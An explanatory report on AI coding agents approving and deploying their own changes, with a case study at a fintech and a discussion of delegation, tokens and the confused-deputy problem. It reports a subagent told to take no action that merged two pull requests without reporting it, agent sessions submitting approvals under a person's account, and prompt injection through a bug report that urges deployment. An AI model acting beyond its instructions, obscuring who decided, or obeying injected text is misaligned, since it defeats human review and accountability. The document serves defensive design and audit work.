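# Authority and attribution when AI agents approve and deploy their own work

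## What does it mean for an AI agent to approve and deploy its own work?

At most organisations that write software, a colleague must review and approve a programmer's change before it reaches users, and the code repository records the approval. Since 2025, AI agents have taken over more and more of this process. An agent can write a change, a second agent can review it, and either can deploy it to the live system. Self-approval means approval by the agent that made the change or by another agent that the same operator directs.

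An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions with tools, such as editing files or running commands. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a repeating loop in which a language model plans a step, surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. The study treats software engineering as the field best suited to agents, because a program can verify the output and errors surface quickly. This also makes it tempting to use automated checks in place of a human reviewer.

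### One change, from request to production

Take a small fault in a web application: the export button produces a spreadsheet with day and month the wrong way round.

Traditionally, a manager or senior engineer writes a request and hands it to a programmer. Now the request can go to an agent, which starts a session, meaning one run of the agent with its own instructions and transcript. The session may start subagents, which are further sessions that each do one bounded step, such as finding every place in the code that formats a date. Agents can also write the instructions. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) describes his three-person engineering team at Bashi AI, a London fintech start-up, where an "orchestrator" session wrote the briefs for other sessions.

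A programmer, or now an agent, edits the code on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version untouched, and then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the main version. This is done through an account on a platform that hosts the code, such as GitHub. The account identifies the user, and a credential, which is a password or token, gives access to it. Some agents have their own accounts and others use a person's. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) examines the documentation of four coding agents and finds both arrangements. GitHub's Copilot agent is listed as the author of its changes, with the person who assigned the task as co-author. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, posts replies to reviewers under the person's username, and only a label in the text marks them as the agent's.

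The next step is automated checks, which machines have long run but people used to write. For example, a test might export a file dated 3 April and compare the result with the right answer. An agent can now write the test, run it, and repair the code until it passes. By default, these checks do not run on Copilot's pull requests until a person with write access clicks a button. GitHub advises reading the code first, but Farrag and Saber observe that the mechanism requires only the click.

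In code review, a colleague reads the difference between the old and new code and comments on it. Agents also review code in bulk. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) covers about 4.1 million review entries from twelve coding agents. An approval goes further than a review because it is a formal verdict that can count toward the stated conditions a change must meet to pass a gate. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) follows one fix that the agent Devin proposed to crewAI, an open-source project. An AI-written review arrived within two minutes, but no approval followed, and Devin closed the proposal after eight days of silence. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved that version in seven minutes, and it was merged into the main code seven minutes later.

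Products differ on whether an AI agent can approve a pull request. Copilot's coding agent cannot approve or merge one, although GitHub's separate Copilot reviewer can now submit approvals that count. Cursor, another coding tool, offers an agent that approves pull requests below a risk level the customer sets.

Merging adds the approved change to the main version. The author or a maintainer used to do this, but Devin's interface now offers a merge button and an automatic merge. Claude Code has an "auto mode", in which a second model vets each action in place of the user. By default, this mode blocks the merge of any change that no person has approved.

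Deployment puts the new version into production, the live system that users depend on. Operations teams used to do this by hand, but many teams have automated it. At Bashi AI, any change that reaches the production branch deploys automatically, so whoever merges a change into that branch also deploys it.

Traditionally, an on-call engineer watches for trouble after deployment. At Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, an agent starts work when an alert fires. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the agent reads the logs, finds the cause, writes the report and sometimes writes a fix, but its account has no permission to deploy that fix. If the fix becomes a new pull request, the cycle starts again with a request from an agent.

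In one project from August 2026, an agent carried out most of these steps, but people still approved the work. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) reports that over two weeks, Claude looked for slow spots in Anthropic's own product, wrote the fixes, opened the pull requests and watched each deployment. Engineers set the goals and approved all of the more than 3,000 changes, an average of over 200 a day.

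### Why a second person approves

Separation of duties is the rule that no single party may both make a change and approve it. It comes from the handling of money. The clerk who receives cheques should not also write off unpaid debts, and a company may require two signatures on a cheque. Banks call their version maker-checker. One employee enters a transaction, and it takes effect only when another confirms it. The two-person rule is stricter, since both people must be present and act together. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers each have a key, and the key slots are too far apart for one person to reach both. The US Air Force also requires each person to know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

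These rules guard against error and fraud, which require different qualities in a checker. The checker has to be competent and attentive to catch errors, and it helps if he doesn't share the maker's assumptions. He has to be independent to guard against fraud, because a dishonest maker already knows what is wrong with the change and wants it approved anyway. A careless but honest colleague is poor protection against a wrong date format, but he is still some obstacle to a thief, who must either recruit him or risk being caught.

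The second danger can arise even when the agent has no bad intent. One of the threats Clinton lists is the "prompt-injected" agent, which follows instructions an attacker has hidden in material it reads. Such an agent can propose a malicious change that looks like ordinary work.

The two-person rule works in a missile silo because one person cannot physically turn both keys. A code platform can only distinguish between accounts. It can check that the account that approved a change differs from the one that proposed it, and people then assume that the two accounts belong to two people. Manji explicitly states the assumption that an account stands for a person. This was never quite true, since colleagues shared passwords and scripts ran under somebody's login, but it was true often enough to base controls on.

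When agents are involved, an account may not correspond to one person. One person can direct sessions that work through several accounts, and a person and any number of sessions can share one account. In crewAI, *Merged, Not Measured* counts 283 pull requests from agents, of which 220 have a comment from a maintainer's account labeled as a review by a crew of AI agents. On 162 of those, nobody else commented except the author. Without the label, a reader who saw only the account name would take each review comment for the maintainer's own.

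### The forms self-approval takes

The simplest case is a session that approves what it has just written. Suppose it changed the date format because it assumed the customers were American. That assumption is still in its transcript when it reviews the change, so its approval adds no independent check. Requiring approval from a second account prevents this only if the session can't use another account.

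A team can instead ask a fresh session of the same model to review the work. The new session has not seen the old transcript and may check things the first session assumed. But both sessions have the same training, so they share any gaps in what the model learned about date formats. A reviewer built on a different model is less likely to share those gaps, though how much less likely has to be measured. Neither arrangement protects against an operator who wants a bad change approved, because the same operator instructs the reviewer. A hidden instruction in a file may also reach both sessions if both read the file.

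Sometimes an agent submits an approval through a person's account, as sessions did at Bashi AI. This is self-approval if the person left the decision to the agent, but not if the person read the change, made the decision and told the agent to submit it. The platform stores the same approval in both cases.

Finally, a rule can do the merging. With auto-merge, someone sets the platform to merge a pull request as soon as its conditions are met, with nobody present. Manji found 24 merges for which an agent session had turned on auto-merge. If the conditions include a person's approval, a person may still have decided. If they are all automated checks, the decision lies with whoever chose the checks, perhaps months earlier and for a whole class of future changes. The rule is only as reliable as its checks, and an agent that gets a date format backwards can write a test that repeats the error,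 so the faulty code passes.

In Cursor's product, a person sets the permitted level of risk once, and an agent then judges each change against it. Clinton also says that Intercom, a customer-service software company, automatically approves 19% of its pull requests.

### Four questions inside the word "approved"

Suppose an engineer, Ana, told a session in the morning to approve anything small that passed its tests, and later that day the session approved the date fix through her account. The platform now shows that Ana approved the change. Whether that is true depends on which of four things one wants to know.

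Who acted? The session did. It was the submitter, the party that entered the approval in the system.

The decider is whoever judged that this change should go ahead, and here it is hard to say who that was. Ana decided that small changes could pass, and the session decided that this one was small, but no person assessed the date fix itself.

Ana may approve her colleagues' changes, but that does not mean she may delegate that power, especially to an agent that wrote the change. Her credential made the session technically able to approve the change, but that does not establish that it had permission. GitHub makes a similar distinction for Copilot. The person who asked the agent for a pull request may not approve it, because otherwise one person could both request a change and approve it.

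If a customer misses a payment because of a wrong date, the session cannot be held responsible in any way that helps the customer. Contracts tend to assign responsibility regardless of who did the checking. Cursor's terms, as Farrag and Saber read them, make the user responsible for evaluating the tool's suggestions, and that responsibility remains even when Cursor's own agent has evaluated them and recorded an approval.

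When a human reviewed the work, the same person was usually the answer to the first three questions and often part of the answer to the fourth, so there was little reason to ask the questions separately. Farrag and Saber divide them similarly, into authority, execution, verification, consequence and record, and apply these categories to nine events from the assignment of a task to deployment. Their scheme has no separate category for the decision. The closest is verification, which covers who must check the work and whether anything compels the check. They are right that the problem is older than agents, since an approval never showed what the approver had understood, but when the approver was human, a team could ask that person.

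### How far the practice has gone in 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, which concern its own staff. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but that also counts scripts and experimental code.

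Clinton, a deputy chief information security officer at Anthropic, attributes more than half of all merged code to an internal version of Claude Tag, an agent that staff call on from Slack. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), an account of a public conversation with two team members, reports that the agent's share of the team's product engineering pull requests was 65% in July. Total merges at Anthropic also grew, from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September, according to GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026).

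All of these numbers come from Anthropic, which sells the agents. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argues that if Anthropic considers the share of AI-written code important, it should publish the number with a more specific account of what it measures. The definition behind the 80% figure provides some of that detail. Anthropic calls lines of code an imperfect measure because they capture quantity but not quality.

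Other companies' practice looks more cautious, at least on the surface. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung, 2026) sorted 29,585 pull requests by who started them and who approved them. With Cursor, Devin and Copilot, agents started at least 96% of the work, but people kept almost all the authority to merge. This kind of study will miss approvals that an agent makes under a person's name without leaving a trace.

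Anthropic's shares are also not evidence of who decided. Clinton writes that engineers are "owning final approval", but also describes code that Claude both reviews and merges, with a log of every approval and a sample that people check later. These statements are consistent if owning an approval means answering for it and having set its terms, but not if it means deciding on each change. Anthropic keeps strict human approval for some entire codebases, so the answer differs across its code. Across all of that code, a person who spent one minute on each merge would need 500 hours to review the merges from one day in September.

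## Can the records show who approved a change?

It is hard to find out afterwards whether anyone spent that minute on a particular change. GitHub stores which account approved a pull request, which version it approved and when, but not who was using the account. At Bashi AI, Manji could find out more because he could match GitHub's records against transcripts of the agent sessions.

### The company and its data

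Bashi AI's software reads a borrower's financial documents and drafts a credit memo for a fund considering a loan. Prospective clients asked how the company protects those documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines a company's controls in areas such as security and confidentiality. One SOC 2 criterion is that a company authorises, tests and approves changes to its system. Bashi AI chose to offer approvals by someone other than the change's author as evidence that it did this, although the criterion does not require a second reviewer.

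The engineering team was made up of Manji, who was the technical lead, and two engineers who wrote and reviewed code. All three used Claude Code. Manji ran many sessions in parallel. Some wrote code, the orchestrator ran the merges, and a "project-management" session reviewed and approved the engineers' pull requests. No agent had its own GitHub account. The engineers' sessions used the engineers' logins, and Manji's sessions used his, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and change the repository's rules.

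The team started using a review rule on 28 September 2026 but suspended it for some merges in the first few days. From 3 October, GitHub blocked every merge into the main branch unless it had a passing test run and an approval from an account other than the author's.

The study covers all 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so the surviving ones go back only to 14 September, but they cover the whole period under the rule. Manji searched about 2,240 session files for commands that approve or merge a pull request and paired each command with the GitHub event that followed. He checked 30 randomly chosen pairs by hand and found one error, a merge he had credited to the wrong agent command.

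### The 71 approvals

From 28 September onward, the lead's account approved 86 of his colleagues' pull requests, and a session submitted every approval. More than half of the approval commands ran a script that approved a change only if every automated check on that exact version had passed. The account also performed 317 of the 332 merges in this period, excluding those from a bot that updates third-party software. Sessions issued the merge command or ran the team's merge script for 262 of these, and turned on auto-merge for 24 more. Another 24 came from one-off agent scripts, and Manji found no command for the last seven.

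From 3 October to the end of the study, 263 pull requests entered the main branch, again excluding the bot's, and all met the rule. For 192, an engineer's account had given a valid approval. For the other 71, the only valid approval came from the lead's account, which means a session had submitted it. In 57 of those 71, the change also carried a marker showing that an agent had worked on it. GitHub's history shows these 57 as one person checking another's work, although an agent had helped build the change and an agent had submitted the approval. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production.

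Manji writes that he made some of the decisions on these 71 changes himself and had a session pass them on, while he left others to sessions that he had told to review the change adversarially. He kept no note of which was which, so the number of changes he never considered could be small or could be most of the 71, and the surviving records don't show how many. An auditor who counted all 71 as violations, or all 71 as decisions by the technical lead, would be claiming more than the evidence supports.

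The 192 approvals from the engineers' accounts are not a reliable comparison group either, because Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines. One engineer told him that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, and that the engineer then checked the findings and decided what to post. The 71 stand out partly because the lead's transcripts survive. Transcripts from all three machines might have shown more approvals submitted by a session.

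### From preparing a change to merging it

The study divides the path of a change into five steps (preparing, reviewing, deciding, submitting and merging) and asks which source establishes each.

The only evidence GitHub gives of who prepared a change is the account that opened the pull request. The transcripts also show the command that opened it. According to the transcripts, agent sessions opened 330 of the 342 pull requests that came from the lead's account without an agent marker and were merged from 14 September onward. Neither source shows how much of the code an agent wrote.

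The transcripts also contain the session's own review of the code, but they don't show what any person read, so Manji asked the two engineers. On a five-point scale, the engineers gave a 3 and a 4 to the statement that they had read and understood every changed line of the pull requests agents built. They gave a 2 and a 3 to the statement that they know whether a colleague or an agent prepared a pull request from the colleague's account. These answers are weak evidence because they come from two people describing their own diligence to their manager, but the study has no other evidence on this step.

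No source records the decision to accept a change. Separation of duties concerns that decision, but GitHub stores only the resulting approval. Even when it is known who made the decision, the entry can omit part of it. On 16 October, one of the engineers approved two pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub stored two ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged both changes without the fix.

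Submitting is the best-documented step. GitHub gives the account, the transcript gives the session, and together they settle who entered the approval.

The same two sources usually show which session or script carried out a merge, but they don't show whose instruction it followed. Sometimes nobody gave an instruction to merge. In August, a subagent with a research task and an explicit instruction to take no action merged two pull requests. The team learned of the merges from a routine query, not from the subagent's report.

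### How much one company can prove

The evidence comes from one repository, less than three months old, at one company with three engineers, and the strict rule had been in force for only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to record, and wrote the paper with Claude's help. Client confidentiality prevents him from releasing the transcripts, so outsiders cannot repeat the matching. He expects that an auditor would take the 71 approvals for the technical lead's own, but no auditor has assessed the evidence.

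These limits matter a great deal for any claim about how common the problem is, but less for the claim that a repository can satisfy a two-person rule on every merge while nobody can tell whether a second person decided to approve the changes. One well-documented case is enough to support that claim. The author is also disclosing a weakness in his own company's controls shortly before an audit, which makes the study more credible on this point.

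### What 29,585 public pull requests show

A wider sample might show how often agents approve changes elsewhere. Chung and Hassan took theirs from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by five coding agents. They treat the account behind the first commit (a saved set of edits) as a pull request's initiator, and the account that merged it as its approver. They count an account as an agent if GitHub labels it a bot or if its login contains a word such as "bot", "copilot" or "claude", and as human otherwise. They sort the pull requests into six categories, based on whether the initiator was a human or an agent and whether a human, an agent or nobody merged the changes.

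An agent both started and merged the work in only 14 of the 29,585 pull requests, or 0.05%. Chung and Hassan report this share as under 0.1%. In the three tools where agents start nearly all the work (Cursor, Devin and Copilot), Chung and Hassan's counts add up to 9 of 8,390, or about 0.11%.

Chung and Hassan also traced all 54 merges by agent accounts (0.24% of all merges), including those where a person had started the work. In 33 of them, a person had reviewed the change before the bot merged it, so the bot was only carrying out a person's decision. The other 21 had no recorded review, but a person may have set up auto-merge or waived the review rule for that change. They conclude that the logs show who executed a merge but not who decided on it.

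Because the submitter and the decider can differ, records can make a person's decision look like a bot's, as in the 33 cases, or an agent's decision look like a person's, as may have happened at Bashi AI. Chung and Hassan could correct for the bots because the human reviews were in the log, but their method would class all 317 merges from the lead's account at Bashi AI as human. They treat the 21 unreviewed merges, 0.07% of the sample, as an upper bound on autonomous authority, but that bound holds only for agents acting under their own names.

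The same weakness may affect how they divide the tools into "agent-led" and "human-led". They describe OpenAI's agent and Claude Code as assistants in human-led work because a human account started at least 95.6% of those pull requests. But the sample includes only pull requests that AIDev attributes to an agent. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* looks for both of these agents by the text they leave, since some agents post under the user's login. *AgenTag* (2026) also notes that agents working at a person's direction use ordinary developer accounts. Part of the contrast between the two groups may therefore reflect whose login each tool uses.

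The data are also old for this subject. About 92% of the pull requests date from April to September 2025, a year before Copilot's reviewer could give approvals that count. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), the feature is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. Copilot's approvals appear under its own name, but a study that treats the merging account as the approver would miss them whenever a person did the merge.

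### Why co-author markers undercount agents

Many studies and teams find agent work by looking for a co-author marker, a line such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude" that a tool adds to the end of a commit message to show that it took part. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code settings*, the marker is on by default, but a user can reword it or remove it by leaving the setting blank. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that Cursor's marker can also be off.

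Usually nobody knows how many commits lack a marker they should have. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a rare exception, a project to turn a mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check, in which agents generated all 2,778 commits. Only 788 of them (28.4%) carry an agent's account name or a co-author marker. The rest appear under people's names with nothing to suggest an agent. This happened because early sessions ran on the developers' own machines and used the Git credentials they found there, and the team set up agent accounts and markers only later. Bashi AI's figures are similar. Manji associates 657 pull requests with agents, and 229 of them, about a third, have an explicit marker.

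A marker can also disappear later. Many teams use a "squash" merge, which replaces all the commits in a pull request with a single new one, and the marker may not survive. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) compares traces in commits with the pull requests in AIDev. For OpenAI's Codex, AIDev lists 814,522 pull requests, but the paper's search found only 843 commits. Claude Code shows the reverse, with 850,157 commits and 5,137 pull requests. The count for a single tool also depends on the search method. Searching only for commits made by Claude's own account finds 3.3% of the Claude Code commits found when the search also includes markers. Both counts miss agents that leave no trace, so even the larger one is a minimum.

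If agents wrote differently from people, a classifier could recover the missing labels. Horikawa and colleagues tested this on 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories by removing the agents' signatures and training classifiers to predict which commits had carried one. Agents had signed 5.9% of the commits in the test. Only a third of the commits that the best classifier flagged had been signed by agents. It relied mostly on message length, since a typical Claude Code commit message has 73 words and a typical human one has 10. When the researchers compared commits of similar size, the classifiers could barely pick out Claude Code's, scoring between 0.54 and 0.60 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

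Some of those apparent false alarms may have been correct, because the test counts commits with no recognised signature as "human", and these probably include unsigned agent work. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) has the same caveat about its own human baseline. In AIDev, *AgenTag* found explicit agent identifiers in 5.0% of the pull requests labelled human. Horikawa and colleagues cite this figure and conclude that tools should record attribution when they make the commit, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later.

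Records can also credit an agent with work it didn't do. TechRadar reports that Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, began adding Copilot as co-author to commits that developers had made without it, including some by developers who had turned off Copilot's chat features. Microsoft reversed the change after complaints. Undercounting is probably the larger problem, but a marker alone doesn't prove that an agent was involved.

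Even a perfectly accurate marker would not show who approved a change. It belongs to a commit, so it concerns who wrote the change, while the approval is recorded in a separate entry.

### What separate accounts for agents would fix

Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and letting only people hold the credentials for approval. If the project-management session had used its own account, the 71 approvals would have appeared under an agent's name, and anyone could have counted them without access to transcripts.

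A separate account also makes it possible to have different rules for agents, but someone has to write them. On GitHub, the permission to open pull requests also covers submitting reviews, so an agent with its own account could still satisfy a requirement for one approval. Manji suggests listing only people as "code owners", the designated reviewers for particular files, and requiring approval from one of them. Agents could still comment and approve, but their approvals would not count toward that requirement. He had not tried this at the time of writing. Three days after the study ended, his agents were still using his account, although he planned to change this before the audit.

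The arrangement fails if an agent can still access a person's credentials. In the mathematics project, a password was already stored on the machine where the sessions ran, so nobody had to give them one. One agent account may also serve hundreds of sessions. A session can write its own identifier into a review, but the identifier is only the agent's claim about itself unless the system ties it to the account.

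Separate accounts would show who submitted an approval much better than they would show who made the decision. If the lead decided to accept a change but had a session submit the approval, an agent's name would appear on his decision. To avoid this, he would have to enter the approval himself, through a channel that no agent can use.

His name on the approval would then be good evidence of who decided, but not of what he had read, so Manji also wants teams to state what a person's approval means. At Bashi AI, according to the one engineer who described it, an approval means that a person checked the review agents' findings and accepted the change, not that anyone read all of the code.

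## How does authority pass from a person to an agent, and from one agent to another?

Whether the project-management session at Bashi AI had permission to approve changes depends on what the technical lead allowed it to do, and on whether he had the right to grant that power. Giving the session its own account would not show either. In computer security, a principal is a person, organisation or program on whose authority an action can be taken. Delegation is when one principal gives another the right to act for it within stated limits. An authority chain is the series of grants that links an action back to a person entitled to permit it.

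### Acting as Ana or acting for Ana

Suppose Ana wants an agent to deploy the date fix. She can let it use her login, or she can give it its own identity and a statement that it acts for her. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard published in 2020 by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls the first arrangement impersonation, because the service cannot tell the agent from Ana. It calls the second delegation, because the agent keeps its own identity and openly represents her. Only Ana appears in the records of an impersonated action, while the records of a delegated action can include both names.

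Even if Ana let the agent impersonate her for only one hour or in only one repository, the service would still attribute the agent's actions to her. These limits reduce the damage an agent can do, but they don't make its actions easier to trace.

Impersonation is common partly because of how OAuth works. OAuth is the protocol behind the screen that asks whether an app may read your calendar. If you agree, the app receives a token, a piece of data that gives it the stated access without your password. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that this design assumes that a person is present to consent and that access is delegated only once, from one app to one service. An agent that works overnight and starts subagents fits neither assumption. Developers who use OAuth unchanged tend to let the agent reuse the person's token or give it a long-lived key with broad access. Reusing the token makes the agent's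 actions look like the person's, and the key may not identify any person.

A partial remedy is a vault that stores the real credentials and gives the agent only a reference to them. The agent can't leak a password it has never seen, but the service it calls still needs a way to identify whom the agent is working for.

### What a chain of grants allows

Attenuation is the rule that authority may shrink but never grow as one principal passes it to the next. For a chain with k grants, the rule is

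Aₖ = A₀ ∩ G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₖ

Here A₀ is the set of actions the person may take, each G is the set of actions that one grant allows, and ∩ gives the actions that both sets contain. Aₖ is the set of actions the last agent in the chain may take.

Suppose Ana starts an orchestrating agent, which starts a subagent to handle deployment. Staging is a copy of the live system that teams use for testing.

| Principal | What its grant allows | What it may actually do |
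|---|---|---|
| Ana | (her own authority) | edit code, deploy to staging, deploy to production |
| Orchestrator | edit code, deploy to staging | edit code, deploy to staging |
| Subagent | deploy to staging, deploy to production | deploy to staging |

The subagent now asks to deploy to production. Its own grant allows this, and so does Ana's authority. But Ana never gave the orchestrator that power, so the orchestrator could not pass it on, and the deployment service should refuse. A service that checked only the subagent's grant, or only Ana's authority, would allow the request. The service, or whoever issued the subagent's credential, can catch the problem only by checking what Ana granted the orchestrator.

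It doesn't matter why the orchestrator wrote such a broad grant. It may have copied a standard list of permissions or followed an instruction hidden in a file. The rule also has to apply when an agent acts. If Ana lost her right to deploy to staging an hour ago, every agent below her in the chain has lost it too.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, gives the same rule in words: in a well-formed system, authority only narrows as it is passed down. The review also places the organisation that runs the agent between the person and the agent. The organisation's policy is then one more set in the formula, so a company can keep agents out of production no matter what Ana allows.

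Real grants are more complicated than lists of actions. One might permit large changes to a single system and another small changes to many, so neither covers everything the other allows. The safe reading applies the tighter limit on both the size of changes and the number of systems. Some rules also depend on history. For example, Ana may approve a change only if she neither wrote it nor asked for it. An agent that acts for her needs the same restriction, and the platform can enforce it only if it counts the agent's work as hers.

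### The confused deputy

The formula assumes that all of an agent's authority for a task comes through one chain. A program with authority from two sources can cause harm even when nobody exceeds the authority they were given. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy illustrates this with a story he calls nearly true, about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers ran a compiler that could write debugging output to a file the customer named. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there. The same directory contained the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing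 information was lost.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to other directories, but customers needed that feature. It could refuse to write to its own directory, but some people had a legitimate reason to write there. Banning writes to the billing file alone would leave other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare let the compiler specify which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

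Intersecting the two authorities would not have solved the problem either. It would have protected the billing file but also stopped the compiler from writing its statistics, since customers had no right to access the statistics file. The compiler needed each authority for a different purpose and had no way to keep the two separate.

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and permits its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that capability systems differ fundamentally from systems that check a requester's permissions, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*.

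Coding agents are in a similar position to the compiler. An agent may hold Ana's permissions and the company's stored credentials while it reads bug reports from strangers. If a report contains the sentence "also deploy this branch to production", the agent may have the right to deploy even though the person who wrote the report does not. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which untrusted text leads an agent to use a person's authority. They recommend checking, at every tool call, both who granted the authority and where the content behind the request came from.

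Capabilities help less here than they would have at Tymshare. The stranger can't supply a capability for production, but the agent may already have one for its real task, and a hidden instruction can lead it to use that capability on the wrong code. Restricting the capability to one revision (one exact version of the code) and one destination would greatly reduce this risk.

### What "speaks for" means

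A server receives messages through a channel, such as a network connection or an encryption key, never directly from a person, so it has to work out whose messages they are. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues set out a logic for this in *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992) and built a system on it at the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation.

Their central relation is "speaks for". A speaks for B if, whenever A says something, we can believe that B says it too. For example, a key may speak for a workstation. The relation is transitive, so if A speaks for B and B speaks for C, then A speaks for C. A principal can also let another principal speak for it. If B says that A speaks for B, the server accepts this. B gains no new power, since it could always have repeated whatever A asked it to say.

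The "speaks for" relation is very strong because it covers every statement. A session with the Bashi AI lead's login spoke for him on everything his account could do, including changing the repository's rules. Lampson and colleagues mention weaker versions that cover only some statements, such as requests to read files. They also let a principal adopt a role with less authority. For example, a user can act as a manager only for certain commands.

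For delegation, they define a separate compound principal, "B for A", for B acting on A's behalf. A must grant the delegation and B must accept it, because both contribute to what "B for A" says. The owner of a resource can then set rules for the combination. In one of their examples, a user may read a file only through an accounting program on an approved machine.

A code platform with this distinction could count an approval from Ana and ignore one from "agent for Ana". It would also have to treat an agent's comment that "Ana approved this" with caution. In the logic, such a comment is the agent quoting Ana, and Lampson and colleagues warn that whoever is quoting could be mistaken or lying. The comment carries Ana's authority only if she has separately delegated to the agent.

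### How a token records the chain

OAuth token exchange provides a standard format for part of this process. A program sends a token to an authorization server, which issues another suited to the next service. The request must include a subject token, which represents the party on whose behalf the program wants access. It may also include an actor token, which represents the party that will act. Without an actor token, only impersonation is possible. If the request includes both tokens, the server can issue one that names both parties, depending on its policy and configuration.

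In the deployment example, the main contents of the subagent's token might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "aud": "https://deploy.example.com",
  "scope": "deploy:staging",
  "act": {
    "sub": "deployment-subagent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "orchestrator"
    }
  }
}
```

The top-level "sub" field identifies the subject, Ana. The "aud" field identifies the service that should accept the token, and "scope" lists the permitted actions. The outer "act" field identifies the current actor, and each "act" inside it identifies an earlier actor, with the oldest nested deepest.

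Jones and colleagues require a receiver to consider only the top-level fields and the current actor when it decides on access. Earlier actors in this list are "informational only". Under the standard, the deployment service can refuse the request because of Ana, the subagent or the scope, but not because the orchestrator handled it earlier, even if the company has since learned that the orchestrator was compromised.

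The nested entries also contain only identities. Limits and expiry times don't belong in them, so the service cannot compute the intersection of G₁ and G₂ itself. It receives the final scope and has to rely on the authorization server to have narrowed it correctly. The standard mentions a narrower token as one possible result of an exchange, but leaves the policy and trust arrangements to whoever runs the system.

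Ana's token can also include a "may_act" field, which identifies a party that may act for her. The authorization server can check this field before it issues anything to the orchestrator. This helps to establish that she permitted the delegation, whereas "act" shows only that the delegation took place.

### Narrowing a token without asking the issuer

Each exchange requires a call to the authorization server, which is inconvenient when an orchestrator starts dozens of subagents. Some capability tokens let the holder add restrictions without contacting the server. Macaroons, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, do this with a keyed hash, a short code that only someone with the right key can compute.

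A service creates the token and attaches a code computed with its secret key. To restrict the token to staging, the orchestrator adds that condition and computes a new code, using the old code as the key. It then passes only the conditions and the new code to the subagent. The subagent can add conditions in the same way, but it can't remove the ones it received, because that would require the earlier code, which it never received. When the subagent uses the token, the service repeats the whole calculation from its secret key and checks that the request meets every condition.

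Each condition works like one of the G sets, so the token enforces attenuation by construction. It does not provide attribution, because a condition doesn't identify who added it. Anyone who obtains a copy of the token can also use it, unless a condition ties it to a particular holder. A team that wants to know which agent delegated to which would also need signatures or a separate log.

### When permission ends in the middle of a task

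Suppose the orchestrator has a token that is valid until 14:30. At 14:05, the orchestrator exchanges it for a new token that gives the subagent an hour, and at 14:10 Ana withdraws her permission. Under the token exchange standard, the two tokens have no lasting link. The issuer may cancel the new token along with the old one, but the protocol doesn't ensure this, so the subagent could keep deploying until 15:05.

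Lampson and colleagues' logic would rule this out, because a conclusion expires as soon as any of its premises does. The subagent's authority would end by 14:30. Their system gave most delegations a lifetime of about 30 minutes and required the delegate to ask for renewal. The user revoked a delegation by no longer renewing it.

Short-lived credentials can expire during an overnight job, when Ana is asleep and can't renew them. Lampson and colleagues proposed a highly available service that would renew credentials on the user's behalf until she told it to stop, but they had not worked out the details. Such a service keeps the job running, but it also means that nobody has to decide at regular intervals whether the job should continue.

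Checking a token with the issuer at every action allows quick revocation but fails when the issuer is unreachable. Tokens narrowed offline are harder to manage because the issuer has no list of the copies. The issuer can still reject the original token's identifier, which disables every token derived from it, but this may also stop work that should continue.

An agent's authority can also change while an approved action waits in a queue. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose order is authorized and then queued. Before a worker submits the order, new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit. The system numbers each state of the agent's authority, and this change moves the number from 41 to 42. The component that submits orders rejects this one because it still carries number 41,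 and the agent has to apply again under the new limit.

A queued deployment could work the same way, as long as the check happens immediately before the change takes effect. Revoking an agent's authority cannot reverse a deployment that has already finished, and revoking it halfway through one could leave the system in a worse state than either the old version or the new one.

### Current proposals for agent identity

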